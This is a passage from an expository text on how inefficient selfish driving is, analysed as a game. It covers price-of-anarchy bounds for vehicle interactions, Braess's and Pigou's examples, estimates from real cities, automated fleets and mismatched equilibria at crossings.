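Small games are easy to check by hand, but a planner faces a new game at every junction. In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi and colleagues look for a guarantee that covers a class of driving games. They bound the cost of any equilibrium the drivers might reach, because finding the most efficient one often takes too much computation.

Zanardi and colleagues model driving as a congestion game, in which each player chooses a set of resources and each resource becomes worse for its users as more players choose it. The familiar example is route choice, where the resources are roads and where Braess's paradox occurs, in which a new road makes everybody slower. Zanardi and colleagues work at a much finer scale. Each of their resources is a small square of road at a particular moment, so the same square at second 3 and at second 4 counts as two resources.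 A trajectory is then the set of these resources that a car uses.

On its own this is too crude, because two cars that pass 10 centimetres apart share no square, so the near miss adds no cost. The model therefore keeps several copies of the grid, which the paper calls proximity levels. At the lowest level a car occupies roughly its own footprint, and at each higher level it occupies everything within a larger circle. In one of the paper's examples the squares are half a metre wide and the circles have radii of 1.5, 3.5 and 6 metres. Two cars then overlap only at the highest level when they are 10 metres apart, at two levels when they are 5 metres apart, and at all three when they are less than 3 metres apart. The modeller gives the lower levels more weight, so the cost climbs steeply as the cars get close.

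If x cars use a square, each has a cost of a·x^d, where a is the weight of the level and d sets how steeply the cost rises with crowding. With d = 1, each additional car adds a to that cost. With d = 2, the second car adds 3a and the third adds 5a. Most driving games add up a closeness cost for each nearby car, which corresponds to d = 1, and Zanardi and colleagues expect d to be small in practice.

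### How the bound works

The proof uses a property known as smoothness. Let γ be an equilibrium and γ* the social optimum, and write C for social cost. Imagine one driver switching alone to their part of the optimum, γ*_i, while everyone else stays at the equilibrium. By definition the switch cannot lower that driver's cost, so J_i(γ) ≤ J_i(γ*_i, γ_-i). Adding up these inequalities over all the drivers gives

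C(γ) ≤ sum over i of J_i(γ*_i, γ_-i)

A game is smooth if there are two constants λ and μ, with μ below 1, that keep the right-hand side at or below λC(γ*) + μC(γ). (They have nothing to do with the multipliers in the ALGAMES solver.) If so, C(γ) ≤ λC(γ*) + μC(γ), and rearranging gives

C(γ) / C(γ*) ≤ λ / (1 − μ)

What remains is to find the constants, and for d = 1 this comes down to counting cars in a single square. Say x cars use the square at the equilibrium and y cars use it at the optimum. Their total costs there are x² and y², leaving out the weight a. When the drivers switch one at a time, y of them use this square, and each finds at most x + 1 cars in it, counting itself. Their costs add up to at most y(x + 1). For all whole numbers x and y,

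y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x²

The two sides are equal when y = 1 and x is 1 or 2. With λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, the price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 2.5.

This much was already known for congestion games in general. Zanardi and colleagues add the personal costs. Let S be the total proximity cost at the equilibrium and P the total personal cost there, with stars for the same totals at the optimum. Personal costs do not depend on the other cars, so they pass through the argument unchanged:

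(2/3)S + P ≤ (5/3)S* + P*

Now suppose that every driver's personal cost is at least α* times their proximity cost, both at the equilibria and at the optimum. The left side is then at least (2/3 + α*)/(1 + α*) times the full equilibrium cost S + P. The right side is at most (5/3 + α*)/(1 + α*) times the full optimal cost. Dividing one by the other, the price of anarchy for d = 1 is at most

(5/3 + α*) / (2/3 + α*)

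If personal costs at least equal proximity costs, α* is 1 and the bound is (8/3)/(5/3) = 1.6. For any degree d, the paper's bound is

[(k+1)^(2d+1) − k^(d+1)·(k+2)^d + α*·D] / [(1 + α*)·D − (k+2)^d + (k+1)^d]

where D = (k+1)^(d+1) − k^(d+1), and k is the whole-number part of the positive solution x of (1 + α*)x^(d+1) = (x+1)^d + α*. For d = 2 without personal costs, the equation is x³ = (x+1)², whose solution is about 2.15, so k = 2. The bound is (243 − 128)/(27 − 8 − 16 + 9) = 115/12, or about 9.6. Other values follow in the same way.

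| | α* = 0 | α* = 1 | α* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d = 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.09 |
| d = 2 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 1.29 |
| d = 3 | 41.5 | 10.5 | 1.72 |

The guarantee is fairly reassuring only when drivers don't mind crowds much more than single cars, or when their personal costs dominate. It also holds only for open-loop plans. The bound of 2.5 is the best possible for congestion games in general, but Zanardi and colleagues leave open whether any driving game reaches it.

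### Fixed costs make the ratio look better

The intuition behind the α* result is sensible. If drivers care mostly about their own trips, their choices barely interact, so selfish plans should be close to optimal. But the ratio also falls for a less interesting reason.

Suppose both drivers at the hurried crossing will later wait 20 seconds at a red light, whoever goes first. The wait is a personal cost, and it changes neither driver's choice. The total costs of the two equilibria are now 43 and 50, so the price of anarchy drops from 3.3 to 1.16, but the bad equilibrium still wastes 7 seconds. A constant like this also raises α*, which lowers the theoretical bound. The definition of α* doesn't distinguish between personal costs that drivers can change and those they can't.

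Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, make the same point about road networks. If everyone must first drive along one access road, lengthening that road doesn't change later route choices but pushes the ratio towards 1. They propose measuring savings instead of costs. A driver's saving is their reservation cost, the cost at which they would rather not travel at all, minus the cost of their trip. The new ratio is the largest possible total saving divided by the total saving at the worst equilibrium.

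In the gap game with a reservation cost of 10 each, the savings are 16 at the optimum and 14 at the equilibrium, a ratio of 1.14. A red light that adds 20 seconds to every cost, including the reservation cost, leaves this ratio unchanged, as would any other constant. But with a reservation cost of 5, the savings are 6 and 4, and the ratio is 1.5 again. Using this measure requires choosing the cost at which a driver would stay at home, which is an odd thing to ask about a single merge. For one encounter, it seems simpler to report the difference between the two outcomes in seconds.

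The choice of scale also matters. If the 10 measures how strongly A dislikes waiting, rather than 10 actual seconds, there is no obvious way to compare it with B's 3. Multiplying all of A's costs by 0.2 changes none of A's choices, but the equilibria now cost 3 and 2, so the one where A yields becomes the better one. Shilov and colleagues suggest multiplying the drivers' savings together when their scales cannot be compared, because rescaling one driver then changes every outcome's product by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

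Zanardi and colleagues' model contains a large constant of this kind. A car alone on the road is still penalised for every square it covers, at every proximity level. With the circle sizes above, weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and d = 1, this penalty is about 177 per time step, while a second car 5 metres away adds only about 55. Every trajectory covers the same number of squares, so none can avoid the constant.

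With two cars and no personal costs, a bound of 2.5 rules out nothing. The worst the cars can do is occupy the same square at every step, which doubles the cost of every square, so no outcome can have a ratio above 2. With three cars, the largest conceivable ratio is 3, so the bound rules out only a little.

Subtracting the constant doesn't work either. Replacing a·x with a·(x − 1) would give a lone car zero cost, but the proof would fail. If one car uses a square at the equilibrium and one car uses it at the optimum, both costs are zero, but a driver who switches to that square may find another car there and incur a cost of a. No choice of λ and μ covers that case. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that the price of anarchy has no upper limit once such cost functions are allowed, even if every cost that can occur is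 positive.

One of their games can be pictured as two cars meeting head-on on a wide track. If both pass on the left, each has a cost of 1. If both pass on the right, where the ground is bad, each has a cost of 20. If they choose different sides, they block each other and each has a cost of 21. Both passing on the right is an equilibrium because a driver who switched alone would raise their own cost from 20 to 21. The social cost of this equilibrium is 20 times the optimum, and replacing 20 and 21 with larger numbers can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

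Piliouras and colleagues also give a reason to think the 2.5 is too pessimistic. The standard examples reach it only because the players are exactly indifferent between the bad plan and the good one. Players who gradually shift towards options that are better for them move away from such an equilibrium, and almost no starting point leads to it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the gap game, where closing the gap is better for each driver whatever the other does, so drivers who learn from experience settle on the bad outcome.

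### What trained cars did

To measure the loss in conditions closer to real driving, Zanardi and colleagues trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Two, three or four cars at a time had to get through an intersection or a merge. At each step, a car could keep its lane, slow down, or change lane to the left or right. Each car was penalised for getting close to other cars, taking longer, accelerating hard, crashing or leaving the road, and rewarded for arriving.

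The experiment compared two ways of training. In decentralised training, each car learned its own policy from its own costs, and the researchers treated the result as an equilibrium. In centralised training, a single policy controlled all the cars and was trained to lower their total cost, and the result stood in for the social optimum. The researchers repeated the training and divided the cost of the worst equilibrium they saw by the cost of the best outcome, averaging each policy's cost over 200 runs.

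| Scenario | Cars | Trained policies | Observed ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection | 2 | 8 | 1.28 |
| Intersection | 3 | 6 | 1.22 |
| Intersection | 4 | 5 | 1.18 |
| Merging | 2 | 10 | 1.41 |
| Merging | 3 | 10 | 1.16 |
| Merging | 4 | 7 | 1.27 |

Separate training runs produced what the researchers call different driving cultures, in which the cars crossed the intersection in different orders, some clearly more efficient than others. Since every ratio was below 1.5, the paper concludes that selfish cars can do very well without central coordination, and that the centralised policy brought only marginal improvements.

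"Marginal" seems too mild for a price of anarchy of 1.41, and the true value is probably higher. Five to ten policies per case, including the centralised ones, are a small sample of the possible equilibria, and Zanardi and colleagues acknowledge that missing the worst equilibrium makes their figures too low. The centralised policy may also fall short of the real optimum, since a joint policy is much harder to train (four cars with four actions each have 256 joint actions at every step). That would overstate the optimal cost, which is the denominator, and make the measured ratio too low again.

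The error could also go in the other direction. The researchers checked that costs had settled during training and relied on theory about learning in potential games to call the result an equilibrium. They do not report how much a single car could still have gained by changing its policy. If a poorly trained policy was not an equilibrium, its cost should not have counted.

The experiment also doesn't test the bound, because the trained cars react to what they see and so use feedback strategies, while the theorem covers only open-loop ones. The rewards include constants, such as the bonus for arriving, that shift the ratio without changing how the cars drive, so a ratio of 1.41 doesn't mean 41 per cent more delay. The experiment does show that the order in which cars go can make more than a negligible difference, even with two cars.

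### When the best equilibrium is a good one

If a planner can choose which equilibrium to compute, it needs a guarantee only on the gap between that equilibrium and the social optimum. In a potential game, the obvious choice is the joint plan with the lowest potential, which is always an equilibrium. How large the gap can be depends on how the potential function weights closeness between cars.

Suppose vehicle A can pass close to vehicle B, at a cost of 5 to each, or take a wider path that costs A 6 and B nothing. A considers only its own cost, so it passes close. The social cost is then 10, whereas the wider path would have cost 6. If the wider path had cost A 5.1, A would still have passed close, and the social cost would have been 10/5.1, or nearly 2, times that of the wider path.

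The price of stability is at most 2 if closeness costs both cars in a pair the same and no cost is negative, as Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*. As in Liu and Liu's planner, the potential counts each pair's closeness cost once, whereas the social cost counts it twice, so the social cost of any plan lies between one and two times its potential. The plan with the lowest potential is an equilibrium, and its social cost is at most twice its potential. That potential is no higher than the optimum's potential, which is no higher than the optimum's social cost, so the equilibrium's social cost is at most twice the optimum's. Unlike the bound of 2.5, this argument does not require a lone car to have a cost for the road it covers.

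Unequal danger weakens the guarantee. Suppose B is a cyclist for whom the same closeness costs 15, while it still costs A 5. A will pass close even if the wider path costs only 5.1, so the total cost is 20 instead of 5.1, a ratio of 3.9. For two road users, Hu and colleagues' bound is 1 plus the ratio of their sensitivities to closeness, here 1 + 15/5 = 4. They conclude that designers of vehicle interactions should avoid strong asymmetries. Between lorries and bicycles, the asymmetry is physical, and a designer can only change how much weight the lorry's software gives it.

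Under one set of assumptions, the price of stability is exactly 1. In *Urban Driving Games with Lexicographic Preferences and Socially Efficient Nash Equilibria*, Zanardi, Mion and colleagues (2021) rank the drivers' objectives instead of adding them up. Each driver puts avoiding collisions first and compares personal costs only between plans that are equally good at avoiding them, so no saving in time can make up for a crash. The researchers show that, under mild conditions, solving a single optimisation problem gives a socially efficient equilibrium, and that having drivers take turns choosing their best responses has good convergence properties.

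*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) points out the importance of assuming that a driver's personal cost depends only on that driver's own actions. Under this assumption, the social optimum, meaning the collision-free joint plan with the lowest total personal cost, is an equilibrium. If a driver could save 2 seconds by switching to another collision-free plan, nobody else's personal cost would change, so the total would also fall by 2 seconds. But the total was already the lowest possible, so no driver can gain by switching.

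The hurried crossing nearly fits this description. Suppose yielding costs A 10 and B 3, whatever the other driver does. The collision-free outcomes then have total costs of 3 (A first), 10 (B first) and 13 (both yield). The lowest-cost outcome is an equilibrium, but so is B going first, so the price of anarchy is still 10/3. If both cars start by yielding and then take turns improving their plans, they reach the better equilibrium only if A revises first. The gap game doesn't fit at all, because a driver's cost of keeping the gap depends on whether the other driver closes theirs, and a shared wish not to crash doesn't change that.

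Another way to get an efficient equilibrium is to design the drivers' rewards for it. *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026) combines selfish and altruistic rewards so that the game's potential is the utility of the whole system, which makes the best joint outcome an equilibrium. This assumes that drivers have those rewards. Ordinary selfish drivers still tend to fall short of the best joint outcome. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models lane choice before a bottleneck and finds that selfish choices differ from the social optimum in every configuration tested.

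### The same total cost, but less safety

All these ratios work with a single total, and a total can look fine while its parts do not. Li and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Path Planning Games*, looked at the parts separately. In their model each vehicle minimises

λT + (1 − λ)G

where T is the time it takes to reach its goal and G is a measure of collision risk. A low λ means that safety matters more. Random disturbances push the vehicles off course, so no path is perfectly safe. Li and Vorobeychik found equilibria by letting the vehicles take turns with best responses, and compared them with joint plans that minimise the sum of everyone's objectives. They did this for two vehicles meeting head-on, two moving in parallel, two at a crossing and three at a crossing.

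The equilibria and the joint plan had similar totals, but at the equilibria the vehicles reached their goals faster and were often much less safe. The difference was largest in the head-on and parallel cases. Letting the vehicles correct for disturbances along the way usually brought the equilibrium closer to the joint plan, except in some of the crossing cases where safety had a low weight.

Li and Vorobeychik's explanation is that each vehicle considers what a crash would do to itself but not to the other vehicle. The structure is the same as in the detour example above, with risk in place of closeness. Suppose two cars each need 20 seconds, and each treats its collision risk as equivalent to another 1.2 seconds. If A slowed down, it would take 1.5 seconds longer, but the risk would fall to the equivalent of 0.2 seconds for each car. A won't slow down because its own risk would fall by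 the equivalent of only 1 second, although the reduction for both cars together would be 2 seconds. The total is 42.4 seconds with selfish driving and 41.9 with the joint plan, a ratio of 1.01, but the collision risk is six times as high with selfish driving.

This result differs from the one for ranked objectives, where putting collisions first makes the best equilibrium efficient, mostly because trajectories are uncertain here. If trajectories are exact, a plan either leads to a collision or doesn't, and drivers can rule out the ones that do. With disturbances, every plan carries some risk. A driver who put safety before everything else would accept any delay to reduce that risk even slightly, and might never pull out. A planner therefore has to accept some risk to make progress, but if it weighs only the harm to its own car, it will accept too much.

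Li and Vorobeychik tested only a few simulated scenes, with square vehicles, a simplified model of motion, and the same λ for every vehicle in a scene. Their test does not show how often real cars would crash. But it does mean that a low price of anarchy in a driving simulator, such as the 1.16 to 1.41 above, is weak evidence about safety unless researchers also report time and collisions separately.

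## Route choice and Braess's paradox

Drivers also slow each other down without competing for the same gap. Each car that joins a busy road makes the trip slightly longer for everyone else on it, and a driver choosing between two routes into town has no reason to consider this delay. The resulting loss can be minutes per trip, rather than the seconds lost when two drivers compete for a gap.

Route choice involves thousands of drivers, so one driver who changes route has a negligible effect on travel times. Nash equilibrium then takes a simple form, which J. G. Wardrop described in 1952 and transport researchers call a Wardrop equilibrium. In this equilibrium, all the routes that drivers use between two places take the same time, and no unused route would be quicker.

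### Pigou's two roads

The standard example is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote about this kind of inefficiency in 1920. Drivers can reach the city by a motorway, which always takes 1 hour, or by a bridge, which takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it.

As long as anyone is on the motorway, the bridge is quicker. Drivers therefore move to the bridge until everybody is on it and the trip takes 1 hour. For any other split, the average time in hours is

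x·x + (1 − x)·1

The average travel time is smallest at x = ½, where it is ¾ of an hour, or 45 minutes. The equilibrium average is 4/3 times the optimum. The bridge is overcrowded at equilibrium because selfish drivers consider only their own travel time of x hours, although each extra driver also adds a total of x hours to the other drivers' trips.

At the optimum, the bridge takes 30 minutes and the motorway 60. Compared with the equilibrium, half the drivers save 30 minutes and nobody is worse off, so this is a Pareto improvement, as in the gap game. But it doesn't last, because each driver on the motorway could save 30 minutes by switching to the bridge.

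### A new road that makes every trip longer

In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can slow everybody down. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either North or South. The roads from Start to North and from South to End are narrow, and each takes n/100 minutes when n cars use it. The roads from North to End and from Start to South are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. At equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route, and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

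Now the city opens a link from North to South that takes practically no time. The first driver to use it drives on both narrow roads, which takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes and saves 25. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is less than 45, so using the link is a best response whatever the others do. Everybody therefore uses it, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85.

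A planner who could assign routes would send 500 drivers over the link. Their trips would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 drivers' trips 67.5 minutes, for an average of 64.7 minutes, about 19 seconds less than without the link. When each driver picks the fastest route for themselves, the link adds 15 minutes to every trip.

The paradox also depends on the amount of traffic. With 2,000 drivers, the link shortens every trip from 55 to 40 minutes. It lengthens trips only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. Above 9,000, nobody uses the link, because the narrow roads take longer than 45 minutes.

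### The 4/3 limit

Pigou's example is the worst case for a large class of networks. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum in a network of any shape. Their proof assumes that each driver is a negligible share of the traffic and that the travel time on each road is a + b·x, where x is the traffic on that road and a and b are not negative.

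The proof resembles the smoothness argument for close interactions. Let x be the traffic on a road at the equilibrium and y the traffic on it at the optimum. If travel times stayed at their equilibrium values, no other distribution of drivers could lower the total, since everyone is already on a fastest route. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the sum of y(a + bx) over all roads. For each road,

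y(a + bx) = y(a + by) + b·y(x − y)

The first term on the right is the road's total time at the optimum. Since y(x − y) is never more than x²/4, the second term is at most a quarter of the road's total time at the equilibrium. Summing over the roads gives C(equilibrium) ≤ C(optimum) + ¼·C(equilibrium), so C(equilibrium) is at most 4/3 of C(optimum). The earlier bound of 2.5 for interacting cars is higher because a car that switches roads in that model adds noticeably to the traffic on the road it joins.

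Real delays are nonlinear because a road slows down abruptly near its capacity. If Pigou's bridge took x⁴ hours, the equilibrium would still average 1 hour but the optimum only about 28 minutes, a ratio of 2.15. *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) gives 2.151 as the upper limit on this ratio for delays of degree 4, which some researchers consider a reasonable model of road traffic. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) shows that the ratio has no upper limit when travel time goes to infinity as a road fills up.

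### Estimates for real cities

Nobody can observe a city's social optimum, so every estimate relies on a calculated benchmark, and the results differ a lot.

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, built a model of Boston's main roads with 88 intersections and 246 one-way links. They took distances and lane counts from Google Maps and used a very steep delay function, in which the extra delay grows with the tenth power of the traffic. They then sent all the traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common and computed both the equilibrium and the optimum. The ratio was highest, 1.30, at 10,000 vehicles an hour. Similar calculations for one pair of places each gave up to 1.24 in London and 1.28 in New York. (Youn and colleagues say that drivers waste 30 per cent of their travel time. A ratio of 1.30 means that the optimum would save 23 per cent.)

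They also looked for Braess's paradox by closing one street at a time and recomputing the equilibrium. Closing any one of six streets in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York shortened the average trip. Most closures lengthened it, and the harmful streets might differ for other start and end points. These results make the paradox plausible in real networks, but they don't justify closing those particular streets.

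The loss from drivers choosing their own routes appears much smaller across a whole city at rush hour. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016) estimated who travels where in the morning peak from mobile phone records, assigned the trips to the road network, and computed average travel times in minutes.

| City | Empty roads | Equilibrium | Optimum | Ratio | Share of congestion delay due to selfish routing |
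| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 1.08 | 18% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 1.08 | 21% |
| Boston | 19.3 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 1.05 | 16% |
| Lisbon | 22.4 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 1.07 | 27% |
| Porto | 15.3 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 1.06 | 28% |

Most of the delay would remain even if a planner chose every route, because there are too many cars. The modelled equilibrium times are mostly longer than those an online map provider gave for the same trips. Çolak and colleagues suspect that real route choice lies between the equilibrium and the optimum.

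Two other studies start from recorded travel. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in another paper called *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used minute-by-minute speeds on roads in Eastern Massachusetts. They converted the speeds into traffic volumes, assumed that these volumes were a Wardrop equilibrium, and found the delay function that best fitted this assumption. They then used that function to compute the optimum. For evenings in April 2012, the ratio averaged about 1.5 on each of three highway networks. On one network it was close to 1 on some days and above 2.2 on others, though part of that variation is probably estimation error. Zhang and colleagues call the numbers only estimates because each conversion step is approximate.

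In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) used data from sensors that thousands of students in Singapore carried on their trips to school. They divided the recorded times by the times Google's route planner gave for the same trips. The ratio was between 1.11 and 1.22 overall. For students who went by car, it was 1.40 against Google's heavy-traffic times and 1.94 against its light-traffic times. These ratios are not really prices of anarchy, because Google's times are not those of a coordinated plan. Light-traffic times in particular leave out congestion that no choice of routes could remove. Of these studies, the figures of Çolak and colleagues are probably the best guide to how much time coordination could save across a whole city.

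A low ratio doesn't mean that traffic is good, either. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) cites studies of Boston, London and New York in which the ratio was 1 in light traffic, fluctuated in moderate traffic, and returned to 1 in heavy traffic. Suppose ten times as many drivers use Pigou's two roads, and the bridge still takes an hour when it carries the original number of cars. Nine tenths of the drivers then take the motorway anyway, which lowers the ratio to 1.03, just as the red light did at the hurried crossing.

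### What route recommendations can change

Navigation apps typically recommend the fastest route for each user. In the two-road model of *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023), traffic settles close to the Wardrop equilibrium when most drivers follow such advice. This can still be faster than drivers keeping to their habitual routes. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* (Metz, 2022) reports a model of Rio during the Olympics in which habitual routes took up to 7 per cent longer than either selfish or coordinated ones.

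Navigation apps also show drivers roads that only locals used to know. Metz notes that traffic on Britain's minor roads grew by 26 per cent between 2010 and 2019, against 12 per cent on major roads. Metz thinks navigation is the most likely main cause, a conclusion reached mostly by ruling out other explanations. If Metz is right, an app that reveals a shortcut acts like Braess's new link, which can help or harm depending on the traffic.

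An app could instead try to steer drivers towards the optimum, but in Braess's network a fully informed driver would ignore advice to avoid the link, since using it is the best response whatever other drivers do. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) therefore studies drivers who don't know the travel times and have to learn them. It simulates 100 to 900 of them on a version of Braess's network where the average travel time is 2 at the equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum.

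Before each trip, every learner receives one of several signals, which could be as arbitrary as a colour. It keeps a separate estimate of each route's travel time for each signal, usually picks the route with the lowest estimate under the current signal, and updates that estimate after the trip. The recommender has access to all these estimates, so it can choose a signal under which a learner currently prefers the intended route, or one under which a bad trip over the link will most discourage the learner from using it again.

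With 93 signals, the learners came very close to the optimum. With only three, they did about as well as learners without signals, who already did better than the equilibrium. Random signals made things worse. Sending a learner the same signal every time has no effect.

This seems unlikely to work on a real road. The recommender needs to know what every driver believes, which Carissimo and colleagues call a "God-like" assumption, and it succeeds by making drivers believe that the link is slower than it is. The researchers do not present the model as directly applicable to people.

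### How large a fleet has to be

An operator who sets the routes of many automated vehicles doesn't have to persuade anyone at each junction, so the outcome depends on how many cars it controls and whose time it minimises. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) gives an example with two roads (a CAV is a connected automated vehicle). With its time unit read as ten minutes, a town road takes 10 + 20q minutes when a share q of the drivers uses it, and a ring road takes 20 + 10(1 − q). At the equilibrium, two thirds of drivers use the town road and every trip takes 23.3 minutes. At the optimum, half use it, and the town road takes 20 minutes and the ring road 25, an average of 22.5.

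The table gives the average time of all drivers, in minutes, when the cars outside the fleet choose selfishly.

| Share in the fleet | Operator minimises everyone's time | Operator minimises the fleet's own time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| 40% | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| 50% | 22.5 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| 100% | 22.5 | 22.5 |

A small fleet does not reduce the average travel time here. Whenever the operator moves a car to the ring road, the town road becomes slightly quicker and a selfish driver switches to it from the ring road. The average falls only once no selfish drivers are left on the ring road. The public-spirited operator reaches this point when it controls more than one third of all cars. The self-interested operator has to control half, because it keeps more of its own cars on the town road.

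In *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024) prove that such a minimum share can exist for self-interested fleets in networks with one start and one destination. When the routes are separate parallel roads, they also show that a larger fleet never makes traffic worse, provided delays grow at least in proportion to traffic and a few technical conditions hold. They cite earlier work in which fleets reduced efficiency in networks with several starts and destinations, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a whole city.

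*Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (Sharon, Albert and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate the smallest share of drivers who must follow an operator's routes to minimise total travel time. The method finds the largest number of drivers who can take their own fastest route at the optimum, and the rest must comply. Across several large, realistic road networks, the required share ranged from 13 to 54 per cent. Planning the best routes for a fleet below the required share is computationally very hard.

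Human drivers don't sort themselves perfectly onto the fastest route, and a small fleet can exploit that. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulated 1,000 drivers who chose between two routes each day based on past experience, with some randomness. After 200 days, a centrally routed fleet replaced some of them. When the fleet was small and minimised its own travel time, its trips got faster and the remaining human drivers' trips got slower. The humans can lose because their choices leave one route faster, and the fleet, which has complete information, fills it.

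### The drivers on the slower road

At Pigou's optimum, drivers on the motorway take no longer than at the equilibrium, but this is particular to his example. In the ring road example, drivers on the ring road take 25 minutes at the optimum, compared with 23.3 at the equilibrium. Each of them could also save 5 minutes by switching to the town road, and if enough of them switch, traffic returns to the equilibrium.

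The operator could have its customers take turns, so that each averages 22.5 minutes. This is faster than the equilibrium, but a customer who left the fleet and always drove on the town road would take only 20 minutes. According to the 2025 paper on fleet operators, no customer would want to leave if every customer minded a minute in the automated car less than 8/9 as much as a minute at the wheel, but this condition is rather restrictive.

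A toll on the faster road is another way to get drivers to accept the slower one. On Pigou's bridge, a toll worth 30 minutes would keep half the drivers on the motorway. But the bridge users would then spend 30 minutes travelling and pay a toll worth another 30, so nobody would be better off unless the revenue went back to the drivers. The best toll also depends on how much weight each driver's delay is given. When Shilov and colleagues simulated tolls on 14,178 trips in Zurich, the toll at which the network was least efficient changed with their assumptions about how to compare costs between groups of users.

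In the five cities that Çolak and colleagues studied, more drivers would gain from coordinated routes than would lose, and they suggest compensating the losers. But the average gain is only 1 to 3 minutes, which most drivers wouldn't notice, and a voluntary scheme has to offer a gain they would notice. Large fleets also have difficulty giving drivers a reason to take part. In the simulation by Jamróz and colleagues, everybody's trips became faster once the self-interested fleet made up more than about 25 per cent of the traffic, but trips improved most for drivers outside the fleet.

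## Several equilibria, mismatched choices and drivers who deviate

It matters a great deal who goes and who yields at a crossing, whereas it hardly matters which drivers take which road when thousands choose between two. The crossing game has one pure equilibrium for each order, and the definition of Nash equilibrium favours neither. Anyone can use the definition to check whether a proposed joint plan is an equilibrium, but it doesn't help two drivers who have just met to choose the same one.

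### Two ways to mismatch

Suppose A follows the equilibrium in which A goes, and B follows the one in which B goes. Both go, and each loses 100. If each follows the equilibrium in which the other goes, both yield and each loses 4. In both cases, each driver has correctly computed an equilibrium and carried out their part of it, but the two parts come from different equilibria.

Two drivers crash if each expects their own favourite equilibrium, and both stand still if each expects the other's. If each picked one of the two equilibria by tossing a coin, they would mismatch half the time, and each driver's average cost would be (100 + 0 + 3 + 4)/4 = 26.75, compared with 3 for a driver who yields to a car that goes.

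An example in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) shows that knowing the other driver's preferences doesn't solve the problem. Car Y finds debris in its lane and can either stay behind it or break the law by passing it in the oncoming lane. Car X is coming the other way and can hold its speed or accelerate. Each car scores the outcomes by which of its rules they satisfy, giving safety top priority. Higher scores are better, and X's score is listed first.

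| | Y stays | Y passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **X holds its speed** | 6, 3 | 6, 6 |
| **X accelerates** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria, (6, 6) and (7, 3). X prefers the second and Y the first, and both know this, but that doesn't tell them which to play. Whatever the other car does, X is safe if it holds its speed and Y is safe if it stays. If both play safe they get (6, 3), which is not an equilibrium, because either could do better by switching alone. Phan-Minh and colleagues lean towards this cautious solution where accidents are possible, but they leave a systematic rule to future work.

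Driving produces several equilibria because one car can pass either in front of another or behind it. When Le Cleac'h and colleagues started their solver ALGAMES from 20 random sets of trajectories for a two-car merge, it always reached one of two solutions, one for each merging order.

Hard collision limits add ranges of equilibria, like the many ways in which two merging cars can split 10 metres of spare road. In an example with three cars, Le Cleac'h and colleagues found that the equilibrium could shift in 17 independent directions, one for each collision limit the cars had reached. Most of the variation came from two of these directions, and each favoured one car over the others. Drivers can mismatch here too. If A plans to take 7 of the 10 metres and B plans on an equal split, they claim 12 metres between them. If A plans to take only 3, they leave 2 metres unused.

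### Choosing at random

The crossing game also has a mixed equilibrium, which treats the two drivers alike. The planner that forecast B's choice compared an expected cost of 100p for going with 4 − p for yielding, where p is the chance that B goes. A is willing to choose at random only if the two are equal:

100p = 4 − p, so p = 4/101

That is about 4 per cent, and the same calculation for B gives the same probability for A.

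In this equilibrium both cars go in (4/101)² of encounters, or about 1 in 640, and both yield in 92 per cent of them. Each driver's expected cost is 4 − 4/101 = 3.96. The arrangement is fair, but both drivers would do better in either pure equilibrium, where even the driver who always yields has a cost of only 3.

Raising the crash penalty from 100 seconds to a more realistic 10,000 doesn't change this. Each driver then goes with a probability of 0.04 per cent, and both go about once in 6 million encounters. The expected cost is still almost exactly 4 seconds, because the drivers spend nearly every encounter waiting for each other.

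The mixed equilibrium is hard to believe as a prediction of what drivers do. Each driver's probability depends on the other driver's costs, because it is set to keep the other indifferent between going and yielding. At the hurried crossing, where yielding delays A by 10 or 11 seconds, B goes with probability 11/101, or 11 per cent, while A still goes with probability 4/101. So A's hurry makes B, rather than A, go more often. The equilibrium is also fragile. When A is not in a hurry and B goes slightly less often than 4 times in 101, A's best response is to go every time.

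### Planners that disagree

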